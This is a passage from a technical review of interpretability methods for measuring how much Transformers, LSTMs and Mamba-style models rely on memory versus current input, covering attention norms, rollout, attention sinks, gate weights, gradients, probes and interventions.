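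So far the example has left out a second route for the current input. A Transformer adds the attention output to the vector that the current token already had, through what engineers call a residual connection. Ferrando and colleagues designed their score for this sum, so the example above is unfair to it. Suppose the current token's vector is (1, 1), and ignore the normalization step that follows. The sum is then (1.3, 1.1), and the current input accounts for (1.6, 1) of it:

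| Score | Memory's share of the attention output | Memory's share with the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 70% | does not apply |
| Norm | 40% | 17% |
| Distance | 100% | 5% |
| Signed contribution | −80% | −10% |

The scores now agree that the current input dominates.

All four scores hold the attention weights fixed. If the two memory slots were removed and the softmax recomputed, the current input would receive all the attention and the attention output would be (2, 0). Memory was limiting the current input's influence by taking 70% of the attention, and none of the scores includes this effect.

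### Vector length in BERT and in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the length of the projected vectors typically varied by about 22% around the average, so tokens can rank differently by attention weight than by norm. The difference was greatest for separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage. BERT gives them a large share of its attention, but their vectors are short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens, compared with close to zero for ordinary tokens.

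Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of uninformative words by shortening their vectors, which attention weights alone can't show.

In translation, attention weights and norms can be checked against human judgments of which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a translation model and, for each English word, picked the German word with the highest attention weight or the highest norm. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norms. Two programs built to align words had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. A model that translates well probably relies on the matching word, so this is reasonable evidence for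 norms, although human alignments don't prove which words the model used.

Ferrando and colleagues prefer distances to norms partly because a few entries in these vectors are unusually large. A norm squares every entry, so those few dominate it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object to distances because a distance doesn't show whether a vector reinforces or opposes the output, and distances don't add up to a meaningful total.

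### Removal tests on four language models

Researchers often settle such disputes by removing tokens. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence in its prediction falls when they remove the tokens that a score ranks highest, so a large drop supports the score. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when they keep only those tokens, so a small drop supports the score. If a classifier's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the top-ranked words and to 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05.

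Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran both tests on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school mathematics problems and educational web pages. In each head, they averaged a token's score over its own position and all later ones. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

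They compared four ways to rank tokens: by attention weight, by attention weight times vector norm, by that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and by the size of the signed contribution. On the mathematics problems, the signed contribution did best and attention weight alone did worst in every model at every removal rate. The order was the same on the web pages, apart from a brief deviation in DeepSeek-7B. Accounting for the vectors' direction improved the ranking more than accounting for their length. Ranking tokens by signed contribution also let Llama keep its normal accuracy at higher removal rates on several question-answering and reasoning tasks.

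They then asked how much of the variation in signed contributions each ingredient explains. The table gives R² for Llama 3.1 8B on web pages, where 1 means all the variation and 0 none:

| Ingredients | All tokens | First token only | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × direction | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
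| Length × direction | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Over all tokens, the attention weight explains almost none of the signed contribution, because the first token receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Without that token, the attention weight still explains less than half, and adding direction raises the figure to 0.834. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that direction matters more than length, but this is true only when the first token is excluded. Over all tokens, adding length helps more than adding direction (0.489 against 0.305). The signed contribution is by definition the product of attention weight, length and direction, so the table describes how the score is made up. Only the removal tests provide evidence about whether the score predicts the model's behaviour.

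### How far the removal tests support the signed score

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from their main comparison because deleting them does disproportionate damage when the ranking depends on attention. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little content, and the first token of a text is usually one. When they included sinks in the rankings, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the largest signed contributions degraded the models more gradually.

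They see this as attention weights wrongly ranking sinks as important. But by the ordinary definition of comprehensiveness, a ranking is good if removing its top tokens makes the model collapse. The signed score may be good at finding the tokens that supply content, but it gives a low rank to some tokens that the models cannot work without. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the scores ranked them so low that removing the supposedly least important tokens damaged the model early.

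The tests also delete from a layer's output the same vectors that the score is computed from. Because the score measures how much of that output a vector accounts for, we should expect it to predict the immediate change better than attention weights do. Perplexity also depends on what all the later layers do with the change, so the test isn't circular, but deleting words from the text or swapping in stored vectors from another text would be a more independent check.

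In both tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by the absolute size of their contributions, so −90% and 90% count the same. The results support taking direction into account, but they don't show that a token with a negative score works against the model's final answer.

A contribution to one layer may not even reach that answer. Suppose the next layer uses only the second entry of the output (0.3, 0.1). That entry comes entirely from memory slot B, so memory's share is 100%. If the next layer uses only the first entry, memory's share is −100% and the current input's is 200%. The score of −80% averages these two cases, weighting the first entry 90% and the second 10%, in proportion to their squares. A later layer could weight them quite differently. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across all layers together, the results became less stable and the signed score's lead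 narrowed, which suggests that contributions to different layers are not directly comparable.

### Following attention through many layers

In the higher layers of a Transformer, as in the recurrent classifiers, the vector at each position already mixes several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the mixture back to the input with a method they call attention rollout. Let $A_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, with one row for each token that receives information. Rollout multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

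$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own vector. Each entry of $R$ is calculated by multiplying the shares along each path from one input token to one final position, then adding the products for all such paths. Fixing the residual connection's share at one half is a guess, and Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that in BERT the residual connection has more influence than attention.

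Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In the last layer, attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with a form of leave-one-out that blanks words, while rollout had 0.71. But attention weights in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single word, reached 0.69. On a larger model trained to judge sentiment, every method agreed poorly with gradients (0.09 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.13 for rollout).

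In both of these models, every token can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the earliest tokens in models that read from left to right. This can badly distort a comparison between memory and current input. For example, suppose a text has one earlier token and the current one, and the current token gives 70% of its attention to the earlier one in every layer. The earlier token can attend only to itself. In each layer, the current token's share shrinks to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of what it was. After 12 layers it is $0.65^{12}$, or about 0.6%, so rollout attributes about 99.4% to memory. With a single layer, the same attention weights would give 35%.

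*AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with its own method, which changes attention and observes the effect on the output, in models that generate text. At finding the passage that answers a question, the paper's adaptation of rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for its own method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout more safely, only to describe how attention connects positions and not how the hidden states actually develop.

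The matrix product also works with other scores. Ferrando and colleagues put their distance-based score in place of the attention weights and compared several methods on BERT, using short film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 |
| Norms, combined by rollout | 0.134 | 0.180 |
| Best gradient method | 0.223 | 0.073 |
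| Distance scores, combined by rollout | 0.317 | 0.044 |

The gradient row shows the best gradient result in each column, and the two results come from different methods. Distance scores ranked first in both columns, and did so with two other models as well. The experimenters removed words from the input, which makes the test more independent of the score than deleting vectors inside the network would. But their scoring method stops before the final classifier, so it would give the same scores whichever answer we wanted to explain.

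Attention is also only part of each layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change at the layer's output. The score therefore includes the effect of the parts of the layer that come after attention, and computing it involves a small intervention.

### Different attention weights with the same output

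*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that a head's output does not determine its attention weights when the text has many tokens relative to the number of entries in the head's value vectors. In BERT, these vectors have 64 entries, so for any text longer than 65 tokens, different attention weights can generally produce the same output.

In the smallest example, each value vector has a single entry, which is 0 and 2 for two memory slots and 1 for the current input. Attention weights of 0.25 for each slot and 0.5 for the current input give an output of 1, as do weights of 0.45 for each slot and 0.1 for the current input. Memory's share of the attention is 50% in the first case and 90% in the second. Signed contributions to the output give the same percentages, so they don't remove the ambiguity.

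Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. It lacks ordinary attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the vectors for those tokens are short. But effective attention can be negative and need not add up to 1, so we can't read it as the share that comes from memory. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that adds up to 1.

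The proof allows any positive attention weights that add up to 1, but a real model has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that short keys limit the combinations of weights a head can produce, and concludes that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof implies, but still not reliably unique.

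This result matters less if we can intervene on the network. In the example, setting the current input's value to 0 lowers the output to 0.5 in the first case and to 0.9 in the second. We can't infer from the output alone which attention weights the network used, but an experiment can reveal them.

### Do attention sinks do nothing?

Attention sinks distort estimates of memory use based on attention weights, because the first token is part of the memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but makes up only 14% of a layer's output. (They report the same figures for a model with 3 billion parameters, so one set may be a copying error.) Adding up the attention on earlier tokens would therefore make the model appear to rely heavily on memory even if it had recalled nothing.

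The usual explanation is that sinks let a head do nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing to contribute, and a token with a tiny value vector adds little to its output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink in certain tasks where a head must stay idle until a trigger appears. Attention that uses ReLU does not need one. The paper also describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in ordinary prose.

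Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink of this kind acts as a gate. If its value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

$$o \approx (1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}) \times \text{the average of the other vectors}$$

where the average uses the remaining attention weights, scaled up to add to 1. A head that gives the sink 90% of its attention reduces everything else to a tenth. When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero, the loss of performance was negligible. Some newer designs build this in. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of the softmax, which absorbs attention and has no value vector at all. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats the success of gates in removing sinks as strong support for the do-nothing account.

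Sinks with short value vectors also occur in language models that fill in masked words over several passes. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that value vectors in one such model had an average length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. The sinks moved from pass to pass. Giving a small model a dedicated sink token raised its accuracy on easy science questions from 44.7% to 55.5%.

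A head can be idle without having a sink, because it can spread its attention over several tokens with small vectors. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 language models. On average, more than 12% of the heads could be switched off while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within about one percentage point of normal. In most models, the length of a head's output was the best way to identify idle heads. Looking only for attention to the first token missed idle heads amounting to more than 7% of the total.

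Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress other information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's projected vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens (an average cosine of about −0.2), while the other tokens' vectors tend to point in similar directions (about 0.2). Perplexity rose steadily as they shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30. They suggest that many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens would otherwise add up to a drift in one direction, and that the sink cancels it.

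Slot A in the earlier example behaves like such a sink. If we vary its attention weight and keep the other two in proportion, the output is shortest when slot A gets about 75% of the attention. At 100%, the output is slot A's own vector, which has a length of 0.5. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama and take it as a sign of active suppression. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sink vector at right angles to the others would produce the same pattern. They also report that without the sink's vector, weak head outputs all point in roughly the same direction as the other tokens' vectors. We should expect this of a positively weighted average of those vectors, whatever the sink's function.

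The shrinking experiment is better evidence, but it seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' result. Both results can be right if the rise in perplexity is too small to matter much for performance. Even a substantial rise would show only that the model uses the sink's vector. Perplexity would also rise if the vector were only a constant offset that later layers had learned to expect. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value as such an offset, a shared bias added to the output at every token. Replacing the sink's vector with one of the same length that points elsewhere would test whether its opposition to other tokens matters.

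Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, ran experiments of this sort on image-recognition Transformers and found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern. Null sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting those vectors to zero changed little. Removing the attention to null sinks was much more disruptive, because the head then had to attend to something else. Broadcast sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, so setting their value vectors to zero changed the later layers substantially. Swapping in the sink vector from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast did not depend on the image.

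The answer may also vary between kinds of model. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that intervening on an image generator's attention sinks did not reduce the quality of its pictures.

In a language model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same marker, that marker's keys and values are therefore identical in every text. Attention to the marker may switch off a head, counteract the contributions of other tokens or add a constant offset, but the marker's vector can't contain information about the rest of the text. Attention to it should not count as reliance on remembered content, even if the model fails without it.

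## Tracing memory through gates, gradients and decoded states

Older recurrent networks keep one state instead of a vector for each earlier step, so they have no attention weights on their past. Many have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. Multiplying the gates together gives something similar to an attention weight.

### Gates as weights on the past

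The LSTM stores its memory in a vector called the cell, $c_t$, and computes its state $h_t$ from it:

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is a tanh of a weighted sum of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell remains, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell reaches the state. The network also computes each gate from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, using separate learned weights.

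Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, put the update inside itself and get

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

The cell is therefore a weighted sum of all past contents. Each weight is the content's input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. With an input gate of 0.5, content has a weight after ten steps of 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, if the forget gates are all 0.9, but only about 0.0005 if they are all 0.5.

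Unlike attention weights, these gate weights are separate for each entry of the cell, can only shrink over time, and need not add up to 1.

To find out how much this sum matters, Levy and colleagues trained LSTMs with parts missing:

| Version | Predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | English–German translation (quality, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 38.2 |
| Content computed from the current input only | 76.0 | 37.8 |
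| Content and gates computed from the current input only | 82.9 | 37.0 |
| No gates | 126.1 | 26.5 |

They conclude that the weighted sum accounts for most of the LSTM's performance. But each row reports a separately trained network, so the second row shows that a network can manage without feeding its old state into new content, while an ordinary LSTM may still rely on this.

### What gate weights leave out

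If the content from step $j$ already contains some of the memory from before that step, the gate weights have the same weakness as attention weights on recurrent states.

Gate weights also don't reflect the size of the content, just as attention weights don't reflect the length of the value vectors. Old content of 0.9 with a weight of 0.17 adds 0.15 to the cell, while new content of 0.05 with a weight of 0.8 adds only 0.04. The output gate matters too, because while it is close to 0, the cell can hold content for many steps with little effect on the output and release it later.

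The weighted sum's most serious omission is that the gates depend on memory. Suppose the input gate is the sigmoid of $4h_{t-1}$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and the new content is 0.8. If the previous state $h_{t-1}$ is close to 1, the gate is about 0.98 and the cell gains about 0.79. If the state is close to −1, the gate is about 0.02 and the cell gains almost nothing. Memory determines whether the current input is stored, yet the weighted sum attributes the whole 0.79 to the new content. In the table, removing memory from the gates raised perplexity from 76.0 to 82.9, so the gates' dependence on memory is probably useful in practice.

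### Gradients with respect to earlier inputs

A gradient includes the effect of the gates, because it follows every path from an earlier input to the present state. Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization*, measure the contribution of input $x_j$ to the state at step $t$ by the norm

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_j} \right\|$$

In a basic recurrent network whose state is a single number, the derivative with respect to the input from $k$ steps ago is

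$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = (s_t W_h)(s_{t-1} W_h) \cdots (s_{t-k+1} W_h)\, s_{t-k} W_x$$

where $s_t$ is the slope of the unit's response at step $t$. This is the signed score for a past input, $W_h^k W_x$, with the slopes that the signed score leaves out. If each bracket equals 0.9, the effect of an input shrinks to 35% after ten steps. If each equals 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times its original size.

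Le and colleagues prove that, in common recurrent networks, each step further back multiplies an input's contribution by at most a constant λ. When λ is below 1, old inputs fade at least that fast. The gates of an LSTM bring λ closer to 1, so old inputs last longer.

These norms are also a fairer basis for comparing past and present inputs than the learned weights. Multiplying the state by ten multiplies every norm by ten, so the ratio of an old input's contribution to the current input's stays the same.

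The results for an LSTM in the same study fit the idea that old inputs fade. The LSTM had to read 50 numbers and then either copy them in order or reverse them. The average delay between reading a number and writing it is about the same in both tasks, but reversing starts with the numbers the network has just read. The LSTM got 49.6% right when reversing and 15.6% when copying.

Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, used gradients to compare recurrent networks with similar accuracy. The networks predicted a whole word from the letters typed so far and the text before it. A network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, was right 52.01% of the time, and an LSTM was right 51.40% of the time. Madsen measured the gradient of the correct word's score with respect to each earlier character. Given only the first two letters of "learning", the GRU network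 had larger gradients on the earlier word "advanced" than the LSTM and gave "learning" a higher probability. When the word "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU network predicted it from one letter, while the LSTM needed at least four.

A few examples could be misleading, so Madsen also compared accuracy by the number of letters already typed. The GRU network was more accurate when few letters were known, and the LSTM was more accurate when more were. This difference, which the overall accuracy had hidden, supports the evidence from the gradients. Madsen warns that the result may depend on the training settings and the task, so it doesn't show that GRUs generally have better long-term memory.

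### Where gradients mislead

*Learning Over Long Time Lags* notes that the gradient of a sigmoid is close to zero almost everywhere. The 2016 paper gives this as one reason why recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant events. It also makes gradients a poor measure of what a trained network remembers. Take a single unit that starts at 0 and follows

$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

If the first input is 3 and all later inputs are 0, the state jumps to 0.995 and stays there; if the first input is −3, it stays at −0.995. The unit therefore stores the sign of the first input indefinitely. But its slope at these values is about 0.01, and ten steps later the gradient with respect to the first input is below 10⁻¹⁶. This flatness also makes the memory reliable, because small disturbances hardly move the state. Changing the first input from 3 to −3 would reveal the memory, since the later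 state would change from 0.995 to −0.995.

A large gradient can also be misleading. In one of Madsen's examples, where the networks saw only the first letter of "schools", the LSTM had sizeable gradients on words from almost the entire passage, but its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with those words. The earlier words evidently affected its output without helping it find the answer.

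The norm also doesn't show whether the network's state keeps past inputs separate. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that different inputs may push the state in the same direction. Suppose a state has two entries and two past inputs both push it in the direction (1, 0). Each gradient has a norm of 1, but the state holds only the sum of the inputs, so raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change it. If the second input pushed the state in the direction (0, 1) instead, the norms would be the same, but the state would hold both inputs separately.

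To detect this, Dobson and Ragni put the gradients for all past inputs side by side in one matrix and compute its stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the inputs can move the state in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The stable rank is 1 in the first example and 2 in the second. In networks with 200 units, the stable rank levelled off well below 200, even when the recurrent matrix was constrained to keep the norms well behaved.

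The constrained network also failed at a standard memory task, adding two marked numbers from a long sequence. A network that stores each input in a separate slot solved it. The task requires storing very few numbers, so a shortage of directions can't be the whole explanation. Dobson and Ragni suggest that when the effects of different steps point in similar directions, it is harder during training to assign credit to the right step. The two networks differ in their whole design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

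### Decoding past inputs from the state

Training a separate reader to recover past inputs from the state avoids the problem of flat slopes. In the one-unit example above, a reader would recover the sign of the first input perfectly.

In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) froze the weights of networks trained to predict the next character of a text. They then trained one decoder to recover the previous character from the network's state, another to recover the one before that, and so on. They call the resulting table of accuracies, by character and distance, a memory signature.

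Recall of earlier characters fell steadily with distance, at different rates for different characters. Enlarging the state from 80 to 640 numbers made earlier characters much easier to recover and lowered perplexity by 15%. In a language model with four recurrent layers, the higher layers held less recoverable history than the lower ones, but in the part of a speech recogniser that processes sound, the last layer held more than the first.

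Some of this accuracy may come from patterns in English spelling that the readers learned. If a state contained only the letter "h", a reader could often correctly predict that the previous letter was "t". Koppula and colleagues used readers with at least as many learned weights as the recurrent layers they read, so the readers had ample capacity to learn such patterns. A fair test would subtract what the latest characters already predict, as Liao and Cao did with camera frames.

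Random inputs remove this problem because no input helps predict another. Herbert Jaeger's measure of memory capacity takes the squared correlation between the input from $k$ steps ago and the best estimate that a trained output unit can make of it, then adds these up over all values of $k$. If the last three inputs can be recovered perfectly and older ones not at all, the capacity is 3. Illium, Schillman and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks to reproduce a number from a given position in a random sequence. A plain recurrent network with five units learned to reproduce any of the last five numbers. It partly failed on the sixth to eighth from the end, and on the ninth and tenth it did no better than always answering 0.5. They trained the whole network to remember, so their results indicate what such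 a network can store, and a network trained for another purpose may store much less.

As with any probe, decoding information from a network's state doesn't show that the network uses it. Koppula and colleagues found that their network remembered "q" well but predicted it poorly, while the reverse was true for "y". This difference doesn't show whether the network uses its memories, because predicting a "q" depends on the letters before it, while a memory of "q" helps predict the letters that follow.

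The opposite error is also possible. A network that keeps a running total can depend on every number it has received, even though none of them can be recovered from its state. This is a counterexample to the claim by Koppula and colleagues that recall of the inputs is necessary for long-term dependencies.

*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tries to stay closer to the network's own computation. In networks trained to repeat a sequence over and over, it projects the state onto directions that each correspond to one stored item, so that every item can be followed through time. This method depends on the network storing its inputs the way the theory assumes.

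### Separating position from input

Part of a recurrent state may depend on neither the content of the memory nor the current input, but only on how many steps have passed. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, separate this part from the rest. They studied networks in which an encoder reads a sequence and a decoder writes another, and split each state into three:

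$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

The temporal part $\mu_t$ is the average state at step $t$ over many sequences. The input-driven part $\chi_x$ is the average difference between the state and $\mu_t$ just after the network receives the word $x$. The remainder $\Delta h_t$ is what is left of the state after subtracting both parts. For example, suppose the state is a single number, its average at step 3 is 2, and it is on average 1 above $\mu_t$ just after the word "run". If the state after "run" at step 3 of one sentence is 3.5, the remainder is $3.5 - 2 - 1 = 0.5$.

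The decoder's attention score for each encoder state was the product of the two states. Splitting both into three parts gives nine terms, and Aitken and colleagues checked which of them determined where the decoder attended:

| Task | What determined the attention |
|---|---|
| Replace each letter with its number in the alphabet | The temporal parts, almost entirely |
| The same, with the output reversed | The temporal parts, with one sequence of states flipped |
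| Sort letters alphabetically | Mainly the encoder's input-driven part and the decoder's remainder |
| Turn commands such as "run left" into actions | The temporal parts, for over 77% of the score |
| Translate English into French | No single term |

The balance therefore depends on the task. The network can find the right place to look by counting steps if that place is the same in every sequence, but it has to use the words if the place depends on them. The French results fall in between, as the temporal parts mattered most near the start of a sentence, before differences in word order and length had built up.

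Any record of earlier words must be in the remainder, because the input-driven part depends only on the latest word and the temporal part only on the step number. Separating the temporal and input-driven parts therefore does not separate memory from current input. This is clearest with the command "run twice", which means "run, run". In the network with both recurrence and attention, the encoder's state after "twice" depended on the verb before it and resembled the state after a second "run". A network without recurrence had the same state after "twice" whatever the verb, and attended to the previous word instead.

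This is also why the method revealed little about a third network, which had recurrence but no attention. Its states had to carry the whole sequence, so the remainder held much of the important information.

The size of the remainder doesn't measure memory either. For French, Aitken and colleagues measured how much the encoder states that followed a given word varied. Subtracting the temporal part removed only 8% of the variance in the recurrent network with attention and 25% in the network without recurrence. The encoder without recurrence has no access to earlier words, so the other 75% of its variance must come from the way word and position combine. Only comparing sentences with the same word at the same position would isolate what the recurrent encoder retains from earlier words.

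### Implicit attention in state-space models

The expansion that Levy and colleagues applied to the LSTM works better on some newer recurrent designs. Selective state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, update their state by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its current input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expand this into a weighted sum of all inputs so far:

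$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$$

The numbers $\alpha_{t,j}$ form an implicit attention matrix. The product of the $A$ terms corresponds to the LSTM's forget gates, and $B_j$ corresponds to its input gate. Unlike softmax attention weights, these numbers can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

This avoids two of the LSTM's problems. The terms being added are the inputs themselves, with no old state mixed in by the recurrence, and the gates don't depend on the layer's state. Memory can still enter through a short convolution before the recurrence, which mixes each token with its neighbours, and through the inputs to higher layers, which already contain information from earlier tokens.

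Separating memory from the current input doesn't even require the full matrix, because each output is the sum of two terms:

$$y_t = C_t A_t h_{t-1} + C_t B_t x_t$$

The first term comes from memory and the second from the current input, but the current input also controls the size of the first. Mamba computes a step size $\Delta_t$ for each token, which affects both $A_t$ and $B_t$. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026), which derives the same structure for the newer Mamba-2, explains that the step size controls how strongly a token writes to the state. It also controls how much the state forgets. For an entry with a decay rate of 1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and writes 20 times as strongly. A small memory term may therefore mean that the current token has just erased the memory.

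The number of matrices is a practical difficulty. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels in each layer, each with its own matrix, while a comparable Transformer has three heads. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels, so positive and negative entries can cancel.

### How researchers have tested implicit attention

Ali and colleagues tested their matrices on image classifiers by masking pixels and measuring the classifier's accuracy, starting with the most relevant pixels in one test and the least relevant in another. Mamba's raw matrices did better than a Transformer's attention weights on the first test (17.3 against 20.7, where lower is better) and worse on the second (34.0 against 40.8, where higher is better). Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to masked patches, and warn against using such scores to compare different models.

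Their formula covers only the recurrence. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, add the convolution, the activation function and a gate that multiplies the output. They also derive matrices for two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. On the same masking tests, the fuller matrices did much better:

| Explanation | Most relevant first (lower is better): recurrence only | Fuller matrices | Least relevant first (higher is better): recurrence only | Fuller matrices |
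|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw matrices | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Combined with gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

This comparison is sound because it concerns a single model. Zimerman and colleagues also used the matrices to pick out the main object in an image and scored the overlap with its true outline. The full version scored 62.5, against 55.8 without the gate and 50.6 without the convolution, so the recurrence alone does not fully describe the layer. But these tests are weak evidence about memory, since an image has no past and the vision models read it in both directions. The fuller matrices also did better in tests on language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, by about 2% on one measure and more than 10% on another.

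Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, offer a more relevant test. They trained small Mamba models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so that the right answer for each token depends on one known place in the past. Their method works out the vector that each earlier token contributes to a layer's output, then scores it by its norm or by the distance measure of Ferrando and colleagues. The table gives the average precision with which each method found the right places, where 1 is perfect:

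| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention of Ali and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Norm of the contributed vector | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Distance to the output | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Including the vectors improved the scores, as with ordinary attention. Pitorro and Treviso took these scores from the layer where they had seen each model learn to copy, so all the methods may look better than they would on a task where nobody knows which layer to inspect.

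The method is also approximate, because a nonlinear activation function, SiLU, comes between the convolution and the recurrence. Its output depends on a sum of several tokens and can't be divided exactly among them. In one model, the error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso removed the function and trained the model further, which brought the error to zero and left its translations about as good as before (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard quality score). But the exact decomposition describes the retrained model, which may not use its memory the way the original does.

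## Interventions on the memory and inputs of trained networks

Experimenters can change a network's memory, run the network and see any effect in the output, so they don't need a formula for what the memory contributes. The change can be as slight as shrinking every number in the memory by 1% or as drastic as replacing the memory with one from another run. The strictest experiments also check whether the output changed in the expected direction.

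### Shrinking the memory by 1%

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents with an LSTM to play Atari video games. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one small patch of the current frame at a time and measured how far the agent's scores for its possible actions moved:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi - \pi'\|^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the list of scores for the original frame and $\pi'$ the list for the blurred one. A memory vector has no patches to blur, so they shrank the LSTM's whole memory vector by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the agent's policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders, they found no clear pattern.

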